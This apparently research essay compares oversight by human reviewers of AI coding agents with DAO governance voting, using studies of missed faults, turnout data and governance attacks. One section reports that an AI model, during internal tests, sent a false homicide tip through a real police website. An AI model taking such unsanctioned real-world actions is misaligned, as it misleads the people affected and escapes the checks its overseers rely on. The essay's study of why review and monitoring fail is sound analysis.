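Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5.

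In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant checked the work beyond running the required checks, but often in a way that could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

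Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault in 35 cases, but didn't recognise what it meant in five of them. In another 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. Unless they also read the code closely, such a check could hardly have led to a rejection, so it amounts to rubber-stamping even though the reviewer is doing something and believes the work is sound.

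Rarity can't explain these misses, because two thirds of the tasks contained a fault. Lack of skill probably explains some of them. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds, but in the second the checks exposed the fault more often and participants were better at recognising it. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

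A visible failure may also have briefly helped participants fix silent faults. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is at most a hint that reviewers can relax after just one good case.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for months

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learnt about it only when Anthropic told them on 7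 October, 81 days later.

Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. That leaves at most 19 days between the discovery and the call to the police.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It listed the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

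None of these accounts describes a person approving the form before the model sent it, so this was late detection rather than rubber-stamping. But it shows that a clean record may mean little, because anyone who judged the test's oversight by its known failures would have found nothing wrong with the tip in August.

### Telling real review from rubber-stamping

Managers can't learn much from a high approval rate about whether reviewers are paying attention, because careful reviewers would also approve most cases when most are good. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer for a second look. This could work for the code reviewers they studied. At an approval rate of 37%, and if cases are independent, about one in 20,000 sets of ten decisions would be all approvals. At 97%, about three in four would be, so a run of ten is no reason for suspicion.

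Assigning cases to reviewers at random and comparing their approval rates would be more useful. If one reviewer then approves a far larger share than the others over many cases, the difference is unlikely to come from the cases. The others may still be objecting too readily.

Time per case can mislead in both directions. Someone who approves a 400-line change within five seconds has not read it, but an experienced developer can properly judge a request to list a folder in one second. The English mammogram readers described earlier sped up by about a quarter without a measurable loss in detection. Long times don't prove care either. The 13.5 hours in the study of code reviewers included the time a pull request spent waiting, and a reviewer may leave one open over lunch. In the Python experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks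 where they missed it, but they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

Counting comments or other activity rewards people for looking busy. A reviewer who knows that a manager counts comments can add a remark about a variable name to every change. In the Python experiment, participants who fixed a silent fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The successful participants may have been reading or thinking during that time, which a monitoring tool could easily record as idleness. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked eye movements and heart activity, and found no reliable sign of success in either.

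Reversals, in which someone later undoes or repairs what a reviewer approved, seem more promising because they depend on how the case turned out. But someone first has to notice the harm. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that showed whether and when the user noticed, 10% of users had realised only later and 8% were still unaware. The true shares are probably higher, since people seldom report harm they haven't noticed.

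Reversals are also too rare to be strong evidence about any one reviewer. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts in a week, one in a thousand is harmful, and every miss is soon discovered. A reviewer who approves everything would have a 37% chance of a week with no reversals, and one who catches 80% of harmful prompts would have an 82% chance. A week with no reversals is therefore only about twice as likely for the careful reviewer as for the one who approves everything.

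Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a fault, as the missed Python faults show. Their sense of how thoroughly they checked may be somewhat better. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the fault they fixed. However, they gave the rating after finishing the task, so finding a fault may have made them feel thorough.

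A better sign may be whether a reviewer's effort varies with the risk. Someone who spends two seconds on every prompt, whether the command lists a folder or deletes a shared branch, is probably not reading the prompts. A reviewer who slows down for deletions and password files is telling at least some cases apart, but may still approve a harmful command that looks routine. Measuring how often this happens requires cases whose correct answers are already known.

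## How do DAO members take part when most votes are routine?

DAO votes are usually lopsided. Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, examined all 133 proposals that members of Compound, the lending service described earlier, created up to November 2022. Eleven were cancelled before voting ended. Of the other 122, 107 passed. On average, 89.39% of the votes on a proposal were in favour, and the median was 99.99%.

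Votes in other DAOs also tend to be one-sided. *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights* (Rossello, Balietti and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,881 proposals on 39 platforms that offer financial services such as trading and lending without a bank. The median margin of victory, meaning the gap between the two sides as a share of all tokens cast, was 0.995, or a split of about 99.75% to 0.25%. The average was 0.85 because a minority of votes were contested. *Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) covers more than 3,000 proposals in 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. On average, 96.8% of the voting power cast was in favour.

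People may still be checking proposals even when votes are nearly unanimous. Sponsors may drop a weak proposal before the vote if the forum discussion goes badly. Six of Compound's 107 successful proposals were cancelled after the vote, before they took effect. DAO members also refuse more often than developers do. Compound's voters defeated 12% of the proposals they finished voting on, while Claude Code users refused 7% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 3% in its later ones.

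Voters tend to side with whoever wrote the proposal. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs vote without paying blockchain fees. By default, Snapshot shows everyone the proposer's vote and the running totals. When both the proposer and other people voted, the proposer's choice received a share of voting power 45.6 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. Without the proposer's own tokens, the gap was 29.7 points. Voters may have copied the proposer, but the proposer may also have backed the option that most people already preferred.

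### Turnout by voters and by voting power

Falk and colleagues, whose voting histories run to the end of 2022, counted both the voters and the tokens behind them.

| DAO | Proposals | Average voters per proposal | Average share of all tokens cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave (lending) | 130 | 121.8 | 3.2% |
| Compound (lending) | 141 | 72.0 | 7.7% |
| Lido (pooled investment in blockchain validation) | 149 | 6.5 | 5.6% |
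| Uniswap (trading) | 29 | 773.3 | 4.6% |

The last column makes turnout look lower than other measures would, because some of the tokens it counts could not be used to vote. In Compound and Uniswap, holders must assign their voting power to a delegate or to themselves before it can be used. About 33% of assigned tokens were used in the average Compound vote, according to Messias and colleagues. Okutan and colleagues cite figures of 31.4% for Uniswap and 39.2% for the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names. For comparison, shareholders of American companies vote about 70% of their shares, according to *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022).

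Turnout is far lower when measured by the number of voters. In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) report that 208,049 addresses held Compound tokens and 368,193 held Uniswap tokens at the end of January 2023. Based on those totals, an average vote involved about one in 2,900 holders at Compound and one in 480 at Uniswap. These ratios are rough because there were fewer holders in earlier years and one person can own many addresses.

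Liu (2025), in *The Illusion of Democracy*, examined 4,963 voting events and concluded that DAOs are inherently prone to low turnout. The DAOs on the Internet Computer seem to contradict this. About 64% of their voting power took part in an average vote, and turnout in all 14 was higher in September 2024 than at launch. Voting there is free, and most of the DAOs reward it. But members can also have their votes automatically follow the majority of a group they choose. These automatic votes count towards turnout, so a member could have a perfect voting record without opening any proposals.

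### Arbitrum loses most of its voters

The Arbitrum DAO governs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Its members have voted since 2023, off-chain on Snapshot and on-chain, where a vote can directly change the software or release funds. The managers of its programme for paying delegates published the voting record up to October 2025 in *DIP v1.7 Final Report*.

| | 2023 (nine months) | 2024 | January to October 2025 |
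|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chain proposals per month | 14.5 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| Votes per off-chain proposal | 25,801 | 9,909 | 3,036 |
| Tokens per off-chain proposal | 142 million | 151 million | 175 million |
| On-chain proposals per month | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Votes per on-chain proposal | 32,565 | 7,875 | 3,658 |
| Tokens per on-chain proposal | 171 million | 166 million | 211 million |

The number of voters on off-chain proposals fell by 88% in two years, while the voting power cast rose by 23%. The average off-chain vote therefore grew from about 5,500 tokens to 58,000.

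Small holders made up most of the voters but had almost none of the voting power. *From Engagement to Rewards* (2024), an earlier report on the payment programme, found that most on-chain voters held fewer than 1,000 tokens. About 97% of the voting power in each vote came from holders with more than 50,000 tokens, a group of roughly 60 addresses. By the report's figures, if every voter with fewer than 1,000 tokens had stopped voting, the total voting power cast would have fallen by only about 1.5%.

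The managers attribute much of the rise in voting power to their payments to large delegates. More tokens also came into circulation over the period, so the share used to vote may not have risen.

Small voters didn't come back when the number of proposals fell, though having too many may have driven them away in the first place. In the first five months of 2024, members voted on 142 off-chain proposals, or 28 a month, with an average of 12,127 votes each. Subtracting these from the year's totals leaves 70 proposals for the remaining seven months, or ten a month, with about 5,400 votes each. In 2025, the number of proposals halved again, and votes per proposal also fell again.

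Much of the early workload was also repetitive. Applications to one grant programme accounted for 97 of the 131 off-chain proposals in 2023, and two later programmes accounted for 109 of the 212 in 2024. Without these proposals, members faced about 3.8 off-chain proposals a month in 2023, 8.6 in 2024 and at most 4.9 in 2025. Members therefore had a similar number of other proposals to consider each month in 2023 and 2025, but only about an eighth as many members voted in 2025.

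Overload could still have reduced participation even after it ended. Someone who stops following a forum because it is too busy may never notice that it has become quieter. The voting record doesn't include members' reasons for leaving, so it can't rule this out.

The managers see the fall in proposals as a sign of maturity, because specialised bodies now handle routine business and delegates can concentrate on larger decisions. That may explain why there are fewer proposals, but not why so many small holders ignore the larger decisions that remain.

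### Do members save their votes for what matters?

Low turnout in each vote could be sensible if people took part selectively, as Swiss voters seem to do. Average turnout in a Swiss referendum is 45%, but 80–90% of the population votes at least once over four years, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026).

Most DAO members never vote. By November 2022, 3,335 addresses had voted at Compound, equal to about 1.6% of the addresses holding tokens, and half of these voters had voted only once. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) found that in the median DAO, only 4.16% of members had ever voted on-chain or submitted a proposal. Some of the others had given their votes to a delegate, but few members can have been picking out the important proposals themselves.

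Turnout doesn't reliably rise with controversy either. Rossello and colleagues used a language model to sort proposals into five subjects and reported the margin and number of voters for each subject. A lower margin means a closer vote.

| Subject | Average margin of victory | Median number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Business strategy | 0.76 | 53.5 |
| Partnerships | 0.83 | 79 |
| Governance | 0.84 | 90 |
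| Features | 0.84 | 115.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.89 | 137 |

Business strategy proposals are the most contested but attract the fewest voters, which suggests that members don't save their attention for contested proposals. The comparison is crude, because subjects may be spread unevenly across large and small DAOs, and only about 117 proposals were about business strategy. Members may also care more about what is at stake than about whether a proposal is contested. A security proposal can matter a great deal even when everyone agrees on it.

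The evidence is mixed on whether DAO members vote more when the stakes are higher. In the Internet Computer DAOs, "critical" proposals, such as transfers from the treasury, typically drew less voting power than other types. Okutan and colleagues think this is mostly because automatic voting takes more effort to set up for critical proposals. If so, turnout on routine proposals is higher because more of the votes are automatic, and we can learn little from the difference about how many people read either kind of proposal.

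The people who did vote on critical proposals rejected them more often than ordinary operational proposals, although still less than 10% of the time in 12 of the 14 DAOs. Every rejected critical proposal was a request to move money out of the treasury. Voters may have examined these requests more closely, or they may have disagreed more often about how to spend money.

Arbitrum offers some evidence that members vote more when the stakes are higher. In 2025, on-chain proposals to change its rules or core software drew an average of 229 million tokens in votes, compared with 198 million for treasury proposals. But rule and software changes also need a higher quorum (215 million tokens in October 2025, against 144 million for treasury proposals), so their supporters had more reason to seek votes. In 2023, the two kinds of proposal drew almost the same voting power.

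Competition may draw some voters. Up to May 2024, Arbitrum's elections for councils and committees attracted the most voting power of any type of vote, averaging 160 million tokens, compared with 136 million for changes to governance. But the Compound proposal with the most voters in the study by Messias and colleagues was nearly unanimous, with 615 of 619 voters in favour and three against.

Feichtinger and colleagues also found that turnout varied between proposals, and inferred that members' interest depends on the content. They are probably right, but a proposal can interest people for reasons unrelated to how much harm it could do. These studies don't support the idea that members reliably vote when a proposal most needs checking.

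### Why the small voters may have left

The falling price of Arbitrum's token may help explain why fewer members take part in its governance. According to DL News' *Arbitrum DAO proposes revamp of voting rules as token tumbles 71%* (2025), the token lost 71% of its value in a year and governance participation fell by half. Someone whose $1,000 holding has shrunk to $290 has less reason to read proposals. Members were considering a lower quorum for major proposals, which one delegate described as "treating a symptom, not the disease".

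DL News does not say how it measured participation. It can't have meant the number of tokens cast, because the managers' figures show that number rose. Large holders also lost money but kept voting. Payments to delegates may have offset the effect of the price on them, so the price could still explain much of the fall in participation among small holders, who received no payments. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing turnout with the price over time while allowing for other changes.

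Many of the lost voters may never have been interested in the proposals. Blockchain projects sometimes give their active users free tokens, called airdrops. People hoping to qualify for one have a reason to vote often, from many addresses, without reading anything. *From Engagement to Rewards* mentions these "airdrop farmers" as a possible reason why more people voted on Snapshot than on-chain.

In other DAOs, some votes could not affect the result because they came from addresses with no voting power. These made up 18% of votes at Compound and almost 30% on an average day at the Ethereum Name Service. Feichtinger and colleagues suspect that many of these voters did not realise they had to assign their tokens to themselves first, though airdrop seekers could produce the same pattern.

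If the voters who left Arbitrum were mostly airdrop seekers, that would explain why the DAO lost so many voters but so little voting power. Their departure also wouldn't have reduced scrutiny, because they weren't providing any. But no study has identified the addresses that left and checked whether they behaved like airdrop seekers, for example by voting in many DAOs within minutes of each other.

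Voting fees can be an obstacle. An on-chain vote at Compound cost $7.88 on average and as much as $294 when the network was busy. The median was $1.48, but the median vote carried a tenth of a token, so even that could be hard to justify. Fees can't explain Arbitrum's decline, however, because votes per proposal fell by 88% on Snapshot, where voting is free, and by 89% on-chain, where voters pay a fee.

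Small holders also have very little chance of deciding a result. In Rossello and colleagues' data, the median voter supplied 0.002% of the tokens cast on a proposal. Such a voter's switching sides could change the outcome only if the margin were below 0.004%. Fritsch and colleagues found just two very close votes among 94 at Compound and Uniswap.

This adds another factor to the reviewer's private calculation from earlier:

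q × p × d × V > c

where q is the chance that one person's vote changes the result. Take the earlier example of a member who would lose $1,000 to a harmful proposal. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is harmful, that a careful reading detects the harm 80% of the time, and that this member's vote is decisive once in a hundred votes. The expected gain from reading a proposal is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000, or 8 cents. Half an hour of reading at $60 an hour costs $30. Even if the member's vote always decided the result, the gain would be only $8.

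The calculation leaves out the forum, where a member who finds a serious fault can persuade people with far more tokens. A careful reader may therefore have more influence than their own votes give them. Even then, reading in this example would be worth the time only if the harm were much larger or the reading much quicker.

The small chance of casting a decisive vote helps explain why turnout is low, but it can't easily explain why turnout fell. Arbitrum's small voters had almost no chance of deciding anything in 2023 either, and more than 25,000 of them voted anyway. The falling price and the departure of airdrop seekers fit the timing better. Both may have contributed, but the published record doesn't show how much.

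### How far the comparison with AI review goes

DAO members are volunteers, so when they are bored or busy they can ignore a proposal, and turnout falls. A bored or busy developer still has to answer the permission prompt before the coding agent can continue, and the quickest answer is to approve it. The same loss of interest could therefore lead to absence in a DAO and rubber-stamping in a coding tool, so Arbitrum's loss of voters is a poor guide to how many developers will stop reading prompts. It is more relevant where review is optional, as when volunteers on an open-source project choose which of an agent's code changes to look at.

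DAO members also own part of what they are protecting, but most own too little for this to make them much more careful. An AI reviewer may be a contractor with nothing to lose, but a sole reviewer has one clear advantage over DAO members because a single refusal can stop the action, so q in the formula is close to 1. The value of q falls when several people review the same case and a majority decides, or when each reviewer expects another to catch the problem.

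DAO members often vote against proposals that have nothing wrong with them. When Compound wanted to hire a security auditor, three companies submitted proposals and members chose one. The two losing bids were not harmful, and members who voted against them had not detected a problem. Most AI reviewers only judge whether an action is safe and matches what the user asked for. Defeated proposals therefore can't be counted as harmful cases caught, and Compound's 12% defeat rate is not a base rate of harm.

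A vote in favour doesn't show that the voter read the proposal. Even a delegate who votes on everything could be copying the proposer or the running total. Balietti and colleagues found that the proposer's choice had an advantage of 27 to 33 points in the largest financial DAOs, compared with 58.8 points across the main sample. People may examine proposals more independently when more money is at stake, but the larger DAOs also have more big holders with views of their own. The votes alone can't show whether any of them opened the code.

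## What happened when a routine-looking DAO proposal was harmful?

A harmful proposal can get through a DAO vote in three ways: too few people turn up to oppose it, enough turn up but vote without examining it, or people examine it but lack the skill to see the fault. These failures need different remedies. An alert that brings in more voters can defeat a plainly harmful proposal, but it may only add votes in favour if the fault is in code the new voters can't follow.

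The best-documented episodes are the ones that went wrong. They can show how review fails, but not how often.

### Too few people came

In July 2024, Compound's members voted on a request to put 499,000 of the DAO's own tokens, worth about $24 million and 5% of its treasury, into an investment scheme for a year. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a large holder known as Humpy, had designed the scheme. According to blocmates' *The A-Z of Compound Finance's Latest 'Governance Attack' Allegations*, Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, warned that the group had skipped the usual forum discussion and that newly delegated tokens suggested a coordinated attack. Humpy replied that a trust would restrict how the scheme could use the money.

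The proposal passed on a Sunday by 682,191 votes to 633,636, and ForkLog's *Compound Community Suspects Governance Attack* reported only 57 voting addresses. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that the proposal had only about 118,600 votes in favour with 34 minutes left. The other 563,591 arrived after that, the last of them eight minutes before voting closed.

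Opponents had good reason to think they were safe. They could see the running total, and two earlier requests from the same group had failed. Forum members also suspected that the group held about 325,000 tokens, but it held more than 680,000. The 633,636 votes against the third proposal were nearly twice what opponents would have needed to beat 325,000. Each of the three proposals drew fewer votes against it than the one before.

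The group seems to have used almost all its tokens, and it won by 48,555 votes. Two more opponents with 25,000 votes each could have reversed the result. Reading the proposal more carefully would have changed little, because the opponents already understood and disliked it.

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker put up more than 20 dummy proposals over two months in 2023 at Synthetify, a small DAO on the Solana blockchain, and found that no one else voted on them. The attacker then hid a harmful proposal among the rest. Members had seven days to object, and none did. The DAO lost about $230,000 and had less than $90,000 left, according to Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed*.

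A month later, Indexed Finance, a DAO that once ran investment funds, nearly lost its treasury the same way. Its members had not voted on anything since mid-2022. An attacker bought tokens and made a proposal, with no title or description, that would have handed over the remaining treasury of about $100,000.

Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO* reports that the alarm came from someone who had tried and failed to blackmail the attacker. The blackmailer then told a former contributor, Laurence Day, who alerted 30,000 followers on social media. The resulting votes defeated the proposal with less than an hour to go, according to The Block's *Indexed DAO to distribute remaining treasury after defeating hijack attempts*. Binance (2023) reports that the margin was about $90 worth of tokens.

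Members had also overlooked an easier way to stop the proposal. The attacker had sold the tokens before voting ended, which allowed anyone to cancel the proposal.

The alarm stopped only the first attempt. Six days later, a second attacker bought more tokens, and members could not gather enough votes to stop the attack. They had already proposed locking the treasury permanently, and their proposal would have taken effect before the attacker's. Neither side wanted that, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the DAO's escape to luck and unorthodox proposals.

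An alarm can also fail to reach people. At Build Finance, an attacker disabled the chat features that would have alerted more members to a proposal, then took about $470,000, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"*.

### People came but did not examine the proposal

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. On 20 May 2023, its members approved a proposal that would supposedly penalise participants who cheated. It closely resembled one they had already passed, and Feichtinger and colleagues attribute its approval to that resemblance. But the proposal's author had added a way to replace part of the code after the vote, and used it to give themselves 1.2 million votes, a majority.

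The Block reported in *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) that by the next morning the attacker had complete control and was selling tokens taken from members. The attacker then proposed to hand control back. Members had to decide whether to trust a second proposal from the same person, who could have outvoted them anyway. The proposal passed by 517,000 votes to none, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). White, who writes a newsletter on technology, put the loss at about $1.1 million.

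Comparing the proposal with the earlier one would have revealed the added feature but not the harmful code, which the attacker put in later. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* points out that members had not voted for the code that ran. The Python setup script described earlier has a similar weakness. Even a careful reviewer needs software that will run only the version they reviewed.

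Other attackers have copied proposals that voters had already accepted. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such proposal at the Pepe Cash DAO. Its text promised about 4 trillion tokens to a named marketing wallet, but the code sent 12.6 trillion to a different address. At Fei, another DAO, the text described a trade with a partner from an earlier approved deal, but the code would have transferred control of the software.

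The Pepe Cash vote is probably the clearest case of voters failing to examine a proposal, because anyone who decoded the transaction would only have had to compare two addresses. At a third DAO, Aggregated Finance, voters approved a proposal to transfer 90 ether (Ethereum's currency) even though its entire description was the letter "a".

Voters often have little information about a proposal unless they read its code. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) covers 122,307 proposals and found that 90% did not explain in detail what their code would do. Cai and colleagues argue that members learn to vote on trust from vague but harmless proposals. That would resemble habituation to permission prompts, but they did not test whether voters became less careful over time.

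Cai and colleagues also built a tool that simulates a proposal before it takes effect and uses a language model to look for actions the description leaves out. On 3,864 labelled proposals, it found 98.3% of the mismatches, and about one in five of its warnings was false. Such a tool could have exposed the Pepe Cash transfer during the vote. It would probably have missed the harmful code at Tornado Cash, because that code did not exist yet during the vote. It also would not have solved the problem of missing votes at Compound in 2024.

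### People examined the proposal but missed the fault

In September 2021, Compound's members approved a change to its reward system by 729,781 votes to none. The change set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers and fixed an earlier fault. Several members had vetted it, according to the newsletter of Tally, a website for DAO voting. The change took effect on 29 September, and within hours people noticed that some users could claim far more tokens than they were due.

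Nobody had tried to deceive the voters. The description gave the purpose correctly, and the author seems to have believed the code would achieve it. More voters would probably have made no difference, because those who trusted the same reviewers would have added to the 729,781.

Early estimates of the loss ranged from $80 million to more than $90 million. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* later reported the higher figure in its title. Two weeks after the error, Compound (2021) reported that some users had returned a total of 163,000 tokens and that about 200,000 were still missing. At the price implied by the first estimates, the missing tokens were worth nearly $60 million.

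Members then discussed more rigorous testing and simulation. The same newsletter encouraged everyone to study the forum thread, a simulation and the code before voting on the next correction. Most members could read the thread, but few were likely to find a fault in the code that the earlier reviewers had missed.

In August 2022, Compound's members unanimously approved an update to the software that supplies it with market prices. Three security firms had audited the code. When the update took effect, it froze Compound's $800 million market for ether, so lenders could not withdraw. Developers found the fault and proposed a fix within about an hour, but the fix had to go through a week-long voting process, according to The Chain Bulletin's *Compound’s cETH Market Temporarily Frozen Due to Code Bug*.

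The auditors may not have examined the final version. Rekt's *Compound Errors* notes that the last audit report was dated 1 April and that developers changed the code 26 days later. This does not prove that the late change caused the fault. If it did, better auditors would not have helped unless someone had asked them to review the code again.

A more recent case involved AI. In February 2026, members of Moonwell, another lending service, approved a routine update to its price feeds. One wrong setting made the software value a token worth about $2,200 at just over a dollar. Traders rushed to exploit the error, which left Moonwell with $1.78 million in bad debt and about 181 borrowers with a net loss of $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026).

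The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) names Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author of the faulty code. Rekt's *Moonwell* blames people for approving code they did not understand. But a reviewer could have caught the error without understanding much of the code, by running the update in a simulation and comparing the resulting price with the market price, which differed by a factor of about 2,000. The reviewers may have lacked a testing routine more than they lacked skill.

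Moonwell had a warning three months earlier, when an error in the price of a different token cost it almost $3.7 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The article also cautions against blaming the AI tool too readily.

### Delays give people a second chance

If a DAO waits before carrying out approved proposals, as Compound does, users also have time to withdraw their money. Of the 24 DAOs with on-chain voting that Pahari and colleagues examined, nine had no such delay and the rest waited one to three days.

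Putting proposals into effect without a delay can be disastrous. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed enough money to control two thirds of the vote at Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to hold a stable value. The attacker put a proposal into effect immediately, causing about $182 million in damage. But a delay helps only if someone looks at the proposal again during that time and has a way to stop it.

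| Approved proposal | Chance to stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | None | The attacker took the money at once |
| Compound's reward update, 2021 | Two-day delay | Nobody found the fault in time |
| Compound's emergency fix, 2021 | Two-day delay | The author cancelled it |
| Compound's price update, 2022 | Two-day delay | Nobody found the fault in time |
| Compound's treasury request, 2024 | Two-day delay | Humpy withdrew it after a settlement |
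| Venus's transfer of treasury control | Veto | The veto holder cancelled it |
| Yuan Finance's malicious proposal | Veto | The veto holder did not act |

The emergency fix shows a delay between approval and execution working well. Within hours of discovering the reward error in 2021, a member proposed temporarily switching off rewards. Voters backed this by 1,045,810 to 162,221, more support than the faulty update had received. But this change would also have been harmful, because it would have broken other companies' services that relied on claiming rewards. The member cancelled it before it took effect.

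In 2024, the delay gave Compound's members time to negotiate but little power. They offered to distribute 30% of the service's reserves each year to people who locked up their tokens, provided Humpy withdrew the treasury request, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024). This concession let the DAO keep its $24 million. Its members later gave someone the power to veto proposals.

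A veto can make up for missing voters because one attentive person is enough. It also lets that person overrule the majority, as happened at Venus, and it doesn't help if the holder isn't paying attention either. Some DAOs have rules to protect against late votes. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Either rule would have given Compound's opponents a chance to respond to the late votes in 2024. Pahari and colleagues found no such protection in 44 of the 48 DAOs they studied.

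Delays also slow repairs. Compound adds two days for study before voting opens, so even an obvious fix takes a week. In 2022, the delay kept the ether market frozen after developers knew how to repair it. In 2021, a fix took nine days to take effect, and about $68 million more in tokens became available in the meantime, according to Rekt. A DAO could avoid much of this by letting a trusted group pause or reverse a change quickly, while keeping the delay for new changes.

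### Why these cases don't give a miss rate

To calculate a miss rate, we would need to know how many harmful proposals reviewers stopped as well as how many they approved. Feichtinger and colleagues found their 28 incidents by searching papers, audits, news reports and social media and by asking experts. News reports cover a $182 million loss, but not a member quietly persuading a colleague to correct a draft.

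Reviewers do stop some bad proposals. According to Four Pillars, the group behind the 2024 vote had earlier requested 92,000 tokens, and Lewellen's warning helped defeat that request. Pahari and colleagues count ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, five of which failed. They also found nine Aave proposals that were cancelled after passing. Not every cancellation means that someone caught a fault, because market conditions can change after a vote.

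The scan by Cai and colleagues is less selective because it started from 10,190 proposals that had taken effect on Ethereum, whether or not anyone had complained. They judged 69 malicious, about one in 150, and another 475 careless. They looked for actions missing from a proposal's description, so they would not have counted an honestly described proposal with faulty code.

Even this scan doesn't show the miss rate, because it leaves out the proposals that voters rejected. The miss rate would be 50% if voters had stopped another 69 malicious proposals, but 1% if they had stopped 6,831.

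The voting record can also be wrong about who objected. From 30 April to 19 August 2021, a fault in Tally's website turned votes against a proposal into votes in favour, so some members who examined a proposal and rejected it are recorded as having approved it. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the fault changed any result.

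## Does paying reviewers make them look harder?

A company or a DAO can pay reviewers for turning up, for showing evidence of their work or for catching harm. Most published results come from DAOs that pay delegates for turning up. These results show how often delegates vote, but very little about whether they read the proposals. A fee for voting probably won't make anyone read more, because delegates earn it whether or not they read.

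### What each payment does to the reviewer's calculation

A flat fee per case gives reviewers no extra reason to look closely, because they get it whether they look or not. In the earlier example, a close look paid the reviewer only if p × d × V > c. It returned 40 cents per case on average and cost $2, a loss of $1.60. If the company adds a fee of $1 for every case the reviewer decides, a reviewer who looks loses 60 cents per case on average, and one who approves without looking gains $1. The difference is still $1.60, and it would be the same if the fee were $100.

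A flat fee can help indirectly. Some people can't afford to review for nothing, and a well-paid reviewer has more to lose by being careless. But the fear of losing the job only discourages carelessness if someone can detect it.

Paying for evidence of work helps if the evidence is harder to produce without looking. Let w be the cost of writing up a case after a real examination, and f the cost of faking an acceptable write-up. A close look then pays if

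p × d × V > c − (f − w)

With the other numbers unchanged, faking has to take $1.60 more of the reviewer's time than honest reporting, or about a minute and a half at $60 an hour. If the reviewer only has to tick a box marked "checked", f and w are equal and the requirement has no effect.

A bonus B for each catch adds directly to what the reviewer gains:

p × d × (V + B) > c

The reviewer in the example breaks even at a bonus of $2,000. The company would pay this once in every 1,250 cases, so it averages $1.60 per case. A flat fee of $1.60 per case would cost the company just as much but would not change the reviewer's choice.

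### Arbitrum pays its delegates to vote

Arbitrum's Delegate Incentive Program paid out $402,080 from May to October 2025, mostly for voting, to an average of 26 delegates a month. In August, the programme cut its rates by about 40% and raised the minimum holding for voting pay from 50,000 tokens to 500,000. According to the *DIP v1.7 Final Report*, large delegates then took part in 99% of votes, up from 85%. Paid delegates' share of on-chain voting power rose from 46% to 62%.

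SEEDGov, the company that managed the programme, wrote the report. Both figures look better than they should. The 99% average covers 23 large delegates in August, 23 in September and 21 in October. Exactly the same numbers of large delegates qualified for payment in those months, so the average probably leaves out anyone who missed too many votes to be paid.

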